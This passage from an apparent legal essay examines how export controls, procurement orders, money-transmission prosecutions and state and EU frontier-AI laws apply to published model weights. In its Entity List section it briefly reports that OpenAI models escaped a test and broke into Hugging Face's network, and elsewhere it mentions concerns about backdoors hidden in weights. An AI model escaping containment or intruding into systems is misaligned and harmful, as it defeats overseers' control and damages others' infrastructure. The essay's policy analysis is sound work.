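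Commerce's best reply is based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If enough answers let a rival copy the model's abilities, access resembles a slow release of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this argument because engineers can also work backwards from object code, the version of a program that a computer executes, to something like its source code, yet the EAR excludes object code from deemed exports. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein also raised the possibility that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. But Commerce's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention such answers.

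One customer, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that the model was informational material. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so there was no longer an order for the court to block. Legion could respond, as the Tornado Cash users did after the delisting, that the government remained free to reimpose the restrictions, since Commerce had imposed and lifted its controls by private letter.

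### Why a letter cannot recall published weights

The government faces almost the reverse legal problem with published weights. Giving someone the weights probably is a release of technology, as the Harvard Law Review essay concedes, because the weights and the architecture together are the entire working model. Commerce therefore wouldn't need to interpret "release" broadly, but it would have to get around § 734.7. The essay calls § 734.7 a "plausible out" for Anthropic too, which seems generous, since Anthropic had sold access to its models but never published the weights.

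The practical problem is worse. Anthropic could obey the June order in an afternoon because every request to Fable 5 passed through its own machines. A releaser that received the same order a month after publishing a model could close its hosted service and take down its download page, but it could do nothing about copies that others had already downloaded. If Commerce changed § 734.7, it could forbid Americans to send the file abroad, but people abroad would already have it and could pass it to each other.

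Timing therefore matters far more for an open model than for a hosted one. A letter from Commerce that arrived before publication could still keep the weights on the developer's servers. The developer might argue that posting a file for everyone is publication, which the EAR do not restrict, and Commerce might answer that the file was still unpublished when the letter came. Whichever side was right, few American companies would upload the weights before the dispute was settled. After the upload, Commerce would have no way to get the weights back, even if it won the argument.

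The senators who wrote in August thought that even the temporary order against the hosted models had done damage. They argued that customers who fear a sudden shutdown will turn to Chinese open-weight models, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order. The price may have risen for other reasons, but downloading a model does protect customers from a sudden shutdown.

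### Kimi K3 and the proposals to restrict Chinese models

The Chinese startup Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). American officials immediately accused Moonshot of distilling it from Fable 5. Moonshot denied this, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged from the timing that Fable 5 had probably made no difference. Commerce could have written to an American developer in the eleven days between launch and publication, but it had no comparable power over a company in Beijing.

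Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* that officials had been looking for ways to restrict Chinese models since 2025. Commerce had considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List and had circulated draft supply-chain rules against open models from China. The White House had considered making American companies that host such models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared harm to innovation blocked all of these proposals, but some of them had left by the time Kimi K3 appeared, and officials began considering the proposals again.

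The Entity List would probably limit access to published weights less than its supporters hope. It bars anyone without a licence from sending specified American goods, software or technology to the foreign organizations it names. It does not cover downloads from them, although Axios's source said that a listing would effectively cut off American access to a developer's models. Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, has been on the list since January 2025. In July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's network, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own machines to analyze the attack. A listing does not make it illegal to run a developer's published weights, though it can make it harder for the developer to buy chips and can deter cautious customers.

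Supply-chain rules cover the right direction of trade, since Executive Order 13873, their usual basis, was aimed at foreign technology coming into the country. In 2024 Commerce used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States and from updating the copies already there. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so cutting off the supplier was nearly as effective as a recall, but a model keeps working without its developer. The order also rests on IEEPA, so the Berman Amendment applies and Commerce would need to show a foreign interest in the transaction. A foreign interest is easy to show when an American company pays Moonshot for access, but much harder when the company downloads free weights from an American website.

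The New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a ban on all Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. This would spare many harmless models, but officials would have to decide what counts as a banned model. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council, asks how a ban would treat an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a startup's improved version, or a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe. Anyone can fine-tune a model and rename it, so a ban on only the original files would be easy to evade. Extending the ban to every descendant would make companies responsible for models whose origins they may be unable to trace.

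Just Security proposes sending complaints about stolen technology to the International Trade Commission, which can bar infringing goods from the American market. For weights, this raises a problem much like the one in *Van Loon*. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission's power over imported "articles" covers only physical things, not digital files that arrive over the internet. Copyright or trade-secret suits in ordinary courts would avoid this obstacle, but the owner would have to prove the theft.

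Senator Tom Cotton (2026) made the security case for restrictions in a letter to Lutnick on July 29. He warned that Chinese developers could hide backdoors in their weights, that audits give only limited assurance, and that defense contractors use Cursor, a coding tool with an agent based on Kimi. He also cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. That estimate looks high, because only about half of the founders in a survey described in a July letter from the startup accelerator Y Combinator and others used open-weight models from any country. But backdoors are a reasonable worry even when the weights are public, because nobody can yet read billions of numbers and predict what a model will do in every situation.

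Y Combinator and 178 other signatories sent the administration a letter asking it to leave open models alone, which OpenAI and Google later backed. An article in Just Security proposes that the government test every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons before allowing it onto the market. This would be fairer than a ban based on nationality. The Commerce Department's standards agency had already run a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3. Like a ban, however, a failed test could keep a model out of American companies' products but could not delete existing copies.

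### The order to remove DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security took a narrower route, using the government's power over its own computers. Its Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, dated July 24 and published in the Federal Register on October 20, required civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems immediately. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes it. National security systems are excluded. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to ask for an exception. Counting from July 24, that period would have ended four weeks before the public notice appeared.

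Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's hosted service and apps. The company's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' systems, and an official who types a sensitive prompt could be sending it there. None of this applies to an agency that runs the weights on its own machines with no outside connection. For that case, the department said only that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". It still ordered agencies to remove both the hosted products and the models. A single rule is easier to administer than one that distinguishes between them, and a buyer is entitled to be cautious.

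The order rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. After an interagency council recommends excluding a supplier, the Director of National Intelligence can issue the order for the intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, and the Defense Department for its own agencies. The first such order, in 2025, was against the software company Acronis (Crowell & Moring, *Off the Supply Chain*, 2025). These orders also impose duties on government contractors. The federal appeals court in Washington read the act broadly when it upheld the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

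This is the one measure of 2026 that plainly covers copies of published weights their developer no longer controls, because the government or its suppliers own the machines. Even there, agencies may struggle to find out which commercial products contain a DeepSeek model, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek. Lindy.ai, a San Francisco startup, cut the cost of running its AI by 90% when it switched from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's open-weight V4, according to Li (2026) in *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology*, an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. Li reported in early November that American technology companies were still opposing wider restrictions.

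### Where *Van Loon* stops

In *Van Loon*, Willett was interpreting one word, "property", in one statute, IEEPA. The 2018 export control act does not depend on ownership. It gives Commerce power over commodities, software and technology based on where they are going and who will receive them, so it can cover an American developer's weights even if no foreigner has ever had a stake in them. The procurement act does not depend on ownership either, because a government can stop buying a product without showing that it belongs to anyone.

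Congress can also regulate transactions directly. After the IEEPA restrictions on TikTok failed, it passed a law in 2024 that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. A similar statute for AI models would not require Treasury to find a foreign interest in each copy, and the Berman Amendment would not block it, because the amendment limits only what the President may do under IEEPA. Opponents would have to rely mainly on the First Amendment.

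Willett's method may still apply more widely than his holding, since a judge could read "export" or "release" as strictly as he read "property". But a plaintiff would find it harder to get such a ruling. The Tornado Cash users sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual means of challenging a federal agency. Congress exempted export control decisions from review under that act. A company in Legion's position therefore has to argue that Commerce acted wholly outside its powers or violated the Constitution, and courts accept such arguments much less often.

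## Convicting developers of running an unlicensed money business

Prosecutors can charge a software developer without establishing who owns the software. Eight months after Treasury lost *Van Loon*, a federal jury in New York convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's three founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. Storm has asked the judge to throw out the conviction, and the outcome depends largely on whether someone can "transmit" money that they never hold.

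### Three ways to be unlicensed

Section 1960 of the federal criminal code, *Prohibition of unlicensed money transmitting businesses* (US Code, 2022), sets a maximum of five years in prison for anyone who knowingly runs, controls or owns any part of such a business. There are three ways to break it. Under the state-licence route, the business lacks a licence in a state that makes this a crime, and not knowing about the requirement is no defense. Under the registration route, the business has failed to register with FinCEN, Treasury's financial crimes bureau. Under the criminal-proceeds route, the business moves money that the defendant knows came from a crime, or money meant to support one.

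Congress added the criminal-proceeds route in the 2001 Patriot Act. By its wording, a company with every licence it needs would still count as "unlicensed" if its managers knowingly moved drug money.

All three routes require a money transmitting business. The statute defines "money transmitting" loosely, to include "transferring funds on behalf of the public by any and all means", and its examples are wires, checks, drafts, faxes and couriers. When Congress first passed the law in 1992, anyone who transferred funds for the public also held them, at least briefly, so nobody needed to ask whether the crime required holding them.

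Prosecutors have used the section against digital money since April 2007, when they brought a case against a service called e-Gold, according to *DOJ Crypto Enforcement Is Shifting To Target Willfulness* (Raymond and Akbari, 2025). E-Gold kept its customers' balances on its own books, whereas Tornado Cash kept none, and only the person with the secret note could withdraw a deposit.

### Does a transmitter have to control the money?

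FinCEN's regulations define money transmission as accepting funds from one person and sending them to another person or place. The bureau's May 2019 guidance on applying this definition to cryptocurrency lists four considerations for wallet providers: who owns the money, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the blockchain, and whether the provider has "total independent control" over the money. A company that holds its customers' keys and can spend their coins is a transmitter, while one that supplies a wallet program and leaves the keys with the customer is not.

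FinCEN also wrote in the guidance that a mixer, someone who takes in coins and sends them out again in a form that is hard to trace, is a money transmitter, but that someone who only supplies anonymizing software is not, because providing a tool is different from moving money with it. Many developers took this as permission to publish non-custodial software, which leaves users in charge of their own coins. They had less reason to be confident about decentralized applications that stay in operation, because FinCEN wrote that if such an application transmits money, its owners or operators may be money transmitters.

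Storm relied on the guidance in asking the court to dismiss the case. Prosecutors replied that one can transfer something without controlling it, as a frying pan transfers heat from the stove to the food. That is true, but making a tool for an activity is different from doing the activity. In September 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla ruled for the prosecutors, holding that money transmitting does not require control. She described control as only one of four tests, according to Protos' *Judge rules crypto protocols can be money transmitters without control*.

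Failla gave her reasons on a conference call and did not plan to publish a written opinion, according to Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss*. Coin Center had filed a brief supporting Storm, so it is not neutral, but it identifies a real difficulty. Money transmission has roughly four definitions: those in Section 1960, the Bank Secrecy Act (the statute behind FinCEN's registration rules), and FinCEN's regulations, plus FinCEN's interpretation of those regulations in its guidance. Failla relied on the statutes. Coin Center objects that the Bank Secrecy Act does not require anyone to register until Treasury issues regulations, so people have to read the regulations, which it considers ambiguous, to find out whether they must register. Courts are supposed to resolve ambiguities in criminal law in the defendant's favor.

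That argument is strong against the registration charge but much weaker against the criminal-proceeds charge, which depends on Section 1960's own definition rather than FinCEN's. Coin Center accepts that the criminal-proceeds charge could survive, but says it is harder to prove because the government must show what the defendant knew.

In 2023, prosecutors preparing a case against another privacy service, Samourai Wallet, asked FinCEN staff about this reading, and the staff had doubts. According to Steptoe (2025), they thought such a service was probably not a money transmitter under the usual test of control, but left open whether some looser, "functional" control might be enough. The Rage published part of an email in which prosecutors acknowledged that the staff's view would make their argument harder. The defendants learned of the exchange only in 2025, about a year after their arrest.

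The Second Circuit, which hears appeals from Failla's court, has since read "money transmitting" broadly in *United States v. Goklu* (2026). Mustafa Goklu exchanged bitcoin for cash in his car for a commission, and he bought roughly $130,000 worth from an undercover agent over six meetings. He argued that he transmitted nothing by handing cash to the same person who had just given him bitcoin. The court disagreed, reasoning that the funds had gone to "another location" because they started in the agent's digital wallet and by the end the agent was holding cash.

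If that counts as transmission, almost every movement of money does. But *Goklu* is of limited help to Storm's prosecutors. Goklu took the bitcoin into his own wallet and paid out his own cash, so nobody disputed that he had controlled the money. The judges also reasoned that a business meets Section 1960's definition if it meets FinCEN's, which requires both accepting funds and sending them on. They did not decide whether a business outside FinCEN's definition can still violate Section 1960, and Storm's conviction may well depend on that.

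### The case against Roman Storm

A grand jury indicted Storm and Roman Semenov in 2023. The money transmitting charge originally used both the registration route and the criminal-proceeds route. In April 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors in a memo to stop "regulation by prosecution" of digital assets, and not to charge anyone for lacking a licence or registration unless the person knew of the requirement and willfully broke it. He did not mention the criminal-proceeds route. On May 15, Storm's prosecutors dropped the registration route and kept the criminal-proceeds one.

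As a result, Steptoe pointed out, a developer might be guilty of running an unlicensed money transmitting business despite having no duty to register as a money transmitter. Raymond and Akbari, whose law firm had filed a brief supporting Storm, expected the memo to change little in practice, because prosecutors had long used the criminal-proceeds route and even indictments under the registration route tended to mention criminal customers. But once prosecutors dropped the registration theory, they had to prove at trial that Storm had joined an agreement to run the business and knew that it was moving criminal money.

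The trial began on July 14, 2025. Prosecutors described Tornado Cash as a single service made up of the pools, the website, the relayers and the token. This mattered because the pools were the one part that Storm could no longer change, while he and his colleagues had continued to run and promote the website. According to the DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), the government told jurors that the service had handled more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds and that the founders had made over $12 million.

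Most of that profit came from TORN. The founders had received a share of the tokens, and the relayer registry gave people a reason to buy them. Prosecutors could therefore connect the founders' income to how much business the mixer did, including criminal business.

Prosecutors also relied on private messages. In April 2022, after US officials had linked a huge theft to North Korea, the developers added a filter to the website that blocked addresses on the sanctions list, and announced it publicly. According to the indictment, they agreed in private that it would not work. A thief could move the coins to a new address first, or avoid the website. Prosecutors faulted the developers for stopping there, when they could have made the website's users identify themselves or screened deposits properly.

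Storm did not testify. His lawyers argued that he had written open-source privacy software, that users always kept control of their money, and that he had no agreement with any criminal. One of their witnesses was Preston Van Loon, the Ethereum developer after whom the sanctions case is named. The defense also had a decent answer on the filter, which was that stricter checks on the website would not have kept North Korea out of the pools if anyone could get around the website. The prosecutors' better point was that Storm could at least have stopped serving criminals through the part he ran. It also looks bad that he publicly announced a safeguard he privately thought useless.

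On August 6, 2025, the jury found Storm guilty on the money transmitting charge. The jurors left the other two counts blank on the verdict form in *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). They could mark only "guilty" or "not guilty", so the form doesn't show which of the government's facts persuaded them.

Judge Failla let Storm remain free and said that the "stability of the verdict is very much in play", according to the DeFi Education Fund. At the end of September, his lawyers filed a motion for acquittal, which asks a judge to set aside a verdict because no reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence. They argued that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to help with it. The government replied in November, and Storm's lawyers responded in December, according to Inner City Press (2026).

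At the April 2026 hearing, Failla asked detailed questions and did not seem ready to decide. According to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, one prosecutor caused a stir by implying that people whose money had mixed with criminal money in the pools might also be liable. Taken literally, that would include the man who used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine. Such liability is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires knowledge.

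Storm's lawyers also cited a Supreme Court ruling from that spring in favor of Cox, an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. The government answered that Storm's conduct "bears no resemblance" to Cox's, according to Inner City Press. The motion was still undecided in late August, when Failla postponed the retrial on the two deadlocked counts from October 2026 to April 26, 2027 (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026).

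If Failla acquits Storm, the government can appeal, because an appeals court could reinstate the jury's verdict. If she refuses, Storm can appeal after sentencing. Either way, the Second Circuit may eventually have to decide whether Section 1960 covers people who never hold the money.

Storm has complained of a double standard. The Block reported that, according to court documents, Chainalysis, the analytics firm that helped the government build its case, ran a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022 and earned fees from it. The difference in treatment is less contradictory under the criminal-proceeds route, because the government has to prove what each defendant knew. Still, Chainalysis's involvement suggests that a respectable company saw nothing obviously illegal in helping to run the mixer.

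### Samourai Wallet and Bitcoin Fog

The two developers of Samourai Wallet, Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill, pleaded guilty a week before the Storm verdict. The app's Whirlpool feature combined several users' coins in one bitcoin transaction and paid each user back the same amount, so an observer could not match what went in with what came out. A second feature, Ricochet, passed coins through extra addresses on the way to their destination. Users held their own keys and approved every transaction, so Samourai was non-custodial in the ordinary sense. But Rodriguez and Hill charged fees and ran the server that organized each Whirlpool round. Switching off that server would have stopped the mixing, which was not true of the Tornado Cash pools.

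The evidence of what they knew was also stronger. Rodriguez had written in a message that mixing was "money laundering for bitcoin", and Hill had recommended the app on a dark-web forum to someone who wanted to clean dirty coins. The indictment cited social media posts implying that Samourai could help Russian oligarchs avoid sanctions, according to Raymond and Akbari. In June 2025 prosecutors dropped the registration theory in this case too.

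On July 30 both men admitted conspiring to run a business that knowingly moved criminal proceeds, and prosecutors dropped the laundering charge, which carried up to 20 years. That November Judge Denise Cote sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison, the maximum, and Hill to four. President Trump told reporters in December 2025 that he would look at a pardon for Rodriguez.

The developers pleaded guilty, so no appeals court has considered whether organizing other people's transactions counts as transmitting their money. The pleas are also weak evidence that the prosecutors' theory is right, because even a defendant with a good legal argument might sensibly accept a maximum of five years in prison rather than risk 25 on the two original charges.

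Bitcoin Fog, a custodial mixer, is a much simpler case. Customers sent it their bitcoin and trusted it to send different bitcoin back. Roman Sterlingov ran it from October 2011 to April 2021, according to the Justice Department. The government estimated that it processed close to $336 million, including $78 million connected to darknet markets, The Rage reports. In March 2024 a jury in Washington convicted Sterlingov of money laundering offenses and of running an unlicensed money transmitting business, and the judge sentenced him to twelve and a half years.

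The D.C. Circuit upheld Sterlingov's conviction in September 2026. He had denied being the operator, but the judges found the forensic evidence connecting him to the service reliable enough and his ties to Washington sufficient for a trial there, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Nobody doubts that the operator of such a service transmits money. Prosecutors can cite the case as proof that running a mixer is sometimes a crime, but it doesn't help them in cases about software that leaves users in control of their own coins.

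### What the defendants did besides write code

Everyone who went to trial or pleaded guilty in these cases had done more than publish a program. Storm and his colleagues ran a website, set up a system of paid relayers and held a token whose value depended on use of the mixer. Rodriguez and Hill ran a server and took fees. In both cases, prosecutors had messages showing that the developers knew about criminal users, and evidence that they kept serving or even courted them. Steptoe thought that the government might treat developers with less continuing involvement differently. That seems a fair reading, although the law would not require prosecutors to do so.

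Awkwardly, maintaining software can increase its author's legal risk. A developer who stays to fix bugs and add safeguards has a website to filter and messages about recent thefts, while one who publishes a program and leaves has no website and probably no such messages. The filter on the Tornado Cash website became evidence against Storm partly because it showed that he could still make changes.

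Section 1960 has little to do with AI, since running a model does not transfer anybody's funds. It could matter to a decentralized training network that takes payments from customers and passes them to the owners of the machines, though FinCEN exempts businesses that move money only as part of providing another service. Prosecutors could more easily use the same kind of proof under a different statute. A company that only publishes weights resembles FinCEN's supplier of anonymizing software, but one that also sells access to a hosted version, adjusts its filters and discusses abusive customers in internal chats would leave a record much like Storm's.

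But prosecutors would usually find it harder to prove knowledge against the releaser of a model. Storm could watch stolen ether arrive in the pools, while a releaser cannot see what people do with downloaded weights. Like any maker of a popular tool, a releaser may know that some users will commit crimes, but Section 1960's criminal-proceeds route applies only if the defendant knows that particular funds came from crime, or if the funds are meant for it.

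### Promises from prosecutors and bills in Congress

Two weeks after the Storm verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, told a cryptocurrency conference in Wyoming that "merely writing code, without ill intent, is not a crime." He went further than Blanche's memo by saying the department would not approve new charges against a third party under the criminal-proceeds route if the software is truly decentralized and only automates transactions between users, and no third party has custody and control of their assets.

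Developers welcomed the speech, but it protects them only as long as the department keeps to it. It applied to new charges, and Storm's prosecutors continued to defend his conviction. The meaning of "truly decentralized" is also open to dispute, and the government would say that Tornado Cash, with its website and relayer registry, never qualified. Because prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, a later administration could prosecute a developer for something done in reliance on Galeotti's promise.

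Only Congress or the courts can give a lasting answer. Under the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Emmer first introduced in 2018, developers who cannot move their users' assets on their own would not be money transmitters. The House passed a version of the bill as part of the CLARITY Act in July 2025, by 294 votes to 134. Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced a separate Senate version in January 2026.

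That same month Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected to including the developer protection in the Senate's CLARITY Act because it would weaken Section 1960. The protection had not become law by late July because Republicans were still rewriting the bill.

A third bill focuses on Section 1960 and would limit the crime to people who control other people's money. Representatives Scott Fitzgerald, Ben Cline and Zoe Lofgren introduced it as the Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act in February 2026, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. Changing only the Bank Secrecy Act would settle who must register with FinCEN. But because of the overlapping definitions that Coin Center described, a prosecutor could still argue that Section 1960, the law Storm was convicted under, has a wider definition of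 its own.

Because all three bills test only for control of the money, they would protect a developer who never touches it but knows that thieves are using the software and profits from them. The laundering and sanctions laws would still apply, but Storm's jury deadlocked on those charges, so prosecutors have good reason to want to keep Section 1960 as it is.

In January 2025, Michael Lewellen, a developer in Texas who had not been charged, sued the Justice Department with Coin Center's support. He asked the court to declare that publishing Pharos, a program for raising money for charity, would not break Section 1960. Donors would pledge cryptocurrency to a smart contract, which would pay the charity if the campaign reached its goal and otherwise let donors take their money back. Lewellen would never control the funds.

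A federal court will hear a case like this only if the plaintiff faces a credible threat of prosecution. The department cited Blanche's memo to argue that Lewellen did not. He could reply that the department was then prosecuting Storm and the Samourai developers over non-custodial software. Still, the more firmly officials promise not to charge developers like Lewellen, the harder it is for those developers to sue for a ruling that would bind future officials.

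## Legal duties that attach to releasing a model

Prosecutors could use Section 1960 against Roman Storm because money transmitting was already a regulated occupation, and they could argue that he had taken it up without following its rules. For years AI had no such occupation, and people could generally train and publish a model without telling any government. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now created something close to a regulated occupation for AI. All four define it mainly by how much computing goes into a model, which avoids the dispute over who controls the copies.

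### Who is a "frontier developer"?

The three state laws share most of their wording, which comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or arithmetic steps. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a fragment of text), so a model with a trillion parameters would exceed that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or started training such a model, and who has used or intends to use that much computing. A frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and has considerably more duties.

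Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new model, covering details such as the model's intended uses, and must report serious incidents to the state. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarize its risk assessments in each transparency report. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon. The developer decides how strict its framework is. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

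None of the three laws exempts open weights. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to someone else "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and publishing the weights does all of that. A releaser also cannot excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that another open model would give the same answers, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if it is publicly accessible from a source other than an AI model of this general kind.

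New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. It also covered models distilled from frontier models at a computing cost above $5 million, according to a summary on JD Supra. Hochul signed a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new version replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also dropped coverage of distilled models. A developer can therefore train a smaller model on a frontier model's answers and publish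 it without having any duties under the act, as long as its own training stays below 10²⁶ operations.

One part of the New York State Senate's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* resembles a licence. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator will be a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that licenses money transmitters in New York. But the act gives the office no power to turn down an applicant it considers unsafe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, whereas the maximum penalty under Section 1960 is five years in prison. Over a year, the fine comes to $365,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the smallest revenue that makes a developer "large".

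The penalty clause is also badly drafted. It applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. That wording might alarm someone running downloaded weights at home, but the clause is better read as covering only large frontier developers, because only they have to file.

Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers must file a disclosure statement like New York's from January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer must keep the full audit report for as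 long as the model is deployed, plus five years. A company that hosts its model can end the deployment by switching it off, but it is much less clear when the deployment of published weights ends, since other people may keep sharing them indefinitely.

Because of the revenue test, a well-funded laboratory with few sales could publish the most capable open model in the world and owe only the short transparency report and the incident reports. It could not be fined under these laws for skipping them, because all three laws reserve the main civil penalties for large developers. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and they required the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, taking into account the views of the open-source community, among others.

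### Who is a "provider" in the European Union?

The EU's AI Act covers many more models, and its basic duties apply regardless of a company's revenue. These duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, and offering a download counts. A company in California or Beijing can therefore be a provider without an office in Europe.

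The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is a thousandth of the American one and is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition, however much computing went into it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

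A provider must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities, give other documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of open-source releases are exempt from both kinds of documentation and from appointing a representative, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the data summary. The summary could be the more awkward duty for a company that publishes its weights but not its training data, as Meta does with Llama.

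To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The provider must also make no money from the release. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a provider loses the exemption if it charges even just commercial users, or if it collects personal data in return for access for any purpose other than security. Llama 3.2's licence would be hard to fit within these conditions because it made the largest companies ask Meta for permission.

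The open-source exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk, and the Commission can add equally capable models trained with less compute. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, but until the Commission agrees, the provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and misuse. The exemption is therefore most useful to providers of models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations.

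Some of these duties also fit open weights poorly. Protecting the weights against theft matters only until publication, because anyone can then download them for free. The developer cannot apply the corrective measures in an incident report to copies that people already have.

### When someone changes a published model

People who download weights often fine-tune them. The European Commission treats these modifiers as providers in their own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴, far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. A modifier who crosses it has to document only the changes and the new training data. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the original provider cannot use the same rule to make its own updates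 count as new models, because the Commission treats them as part of the original model's lifecycle.

The state laws have no separate rule for modifiers. Their definition of a frontier model counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned frontier model is probably still a frontier model. But in California and New York, a frontier developer must personally have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, which excludes nearly everyone who starts from someone else's weights. Illinois defines the developer as a person who "trains" a frontier model using that much computing. The state could argue that the original run counts toward the modifier's total, but the more natural reading gives the same result as in California.

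Both approaches measure effort, which is a poor guide to danger. Nobel and colleagues reported in their earlier article that a determined person could strip a model's safeguards for under $200. That is far less than a third of what it takes to train a leading model, so the person who makes the model dangerous has no duties under the EU test, while a company that spends heavily on training a model to use Finnish might become a provider.

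Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a computing threshold with a check on whether the modification adds or increases risks. They also suggest testing the modified model against the original to find out which one caused a harmful output. That comparison is easy when the original's weights are published, because anyone can obtain them. The risk check would be harder to apply than the threshold, because a small firm can quickly add up how much computing it used but may lack the expertise to judge whether its changes have made the model more dangerous.

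### One model in three pairs of hands

Suppose in 2028 an American company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes the weights for anyone to use. A ten-person firm fine-tunes a copy for legal work, using 10²¹ operations, and publishes the result. A hobbyist then reposts the firm's version on another site under a new name. The firm would become a provider in the EU only if it used about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about 67,000 times as many as it did.

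| | The company | The small firm | The hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | A published framework, a transparency report with risk summaries, and incident reports within 15 days | Nothing | Nothing |
| **New York** | Much the same, but with incident reports within 72 hours, a filed disclosure and a share of the regulator's costs | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Illinois** | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Probably nothing | Nothing |
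| **EU** | All the duties for models with systemic risk, and no open-source exemption | Nothing as a provider of the model | Nothing |

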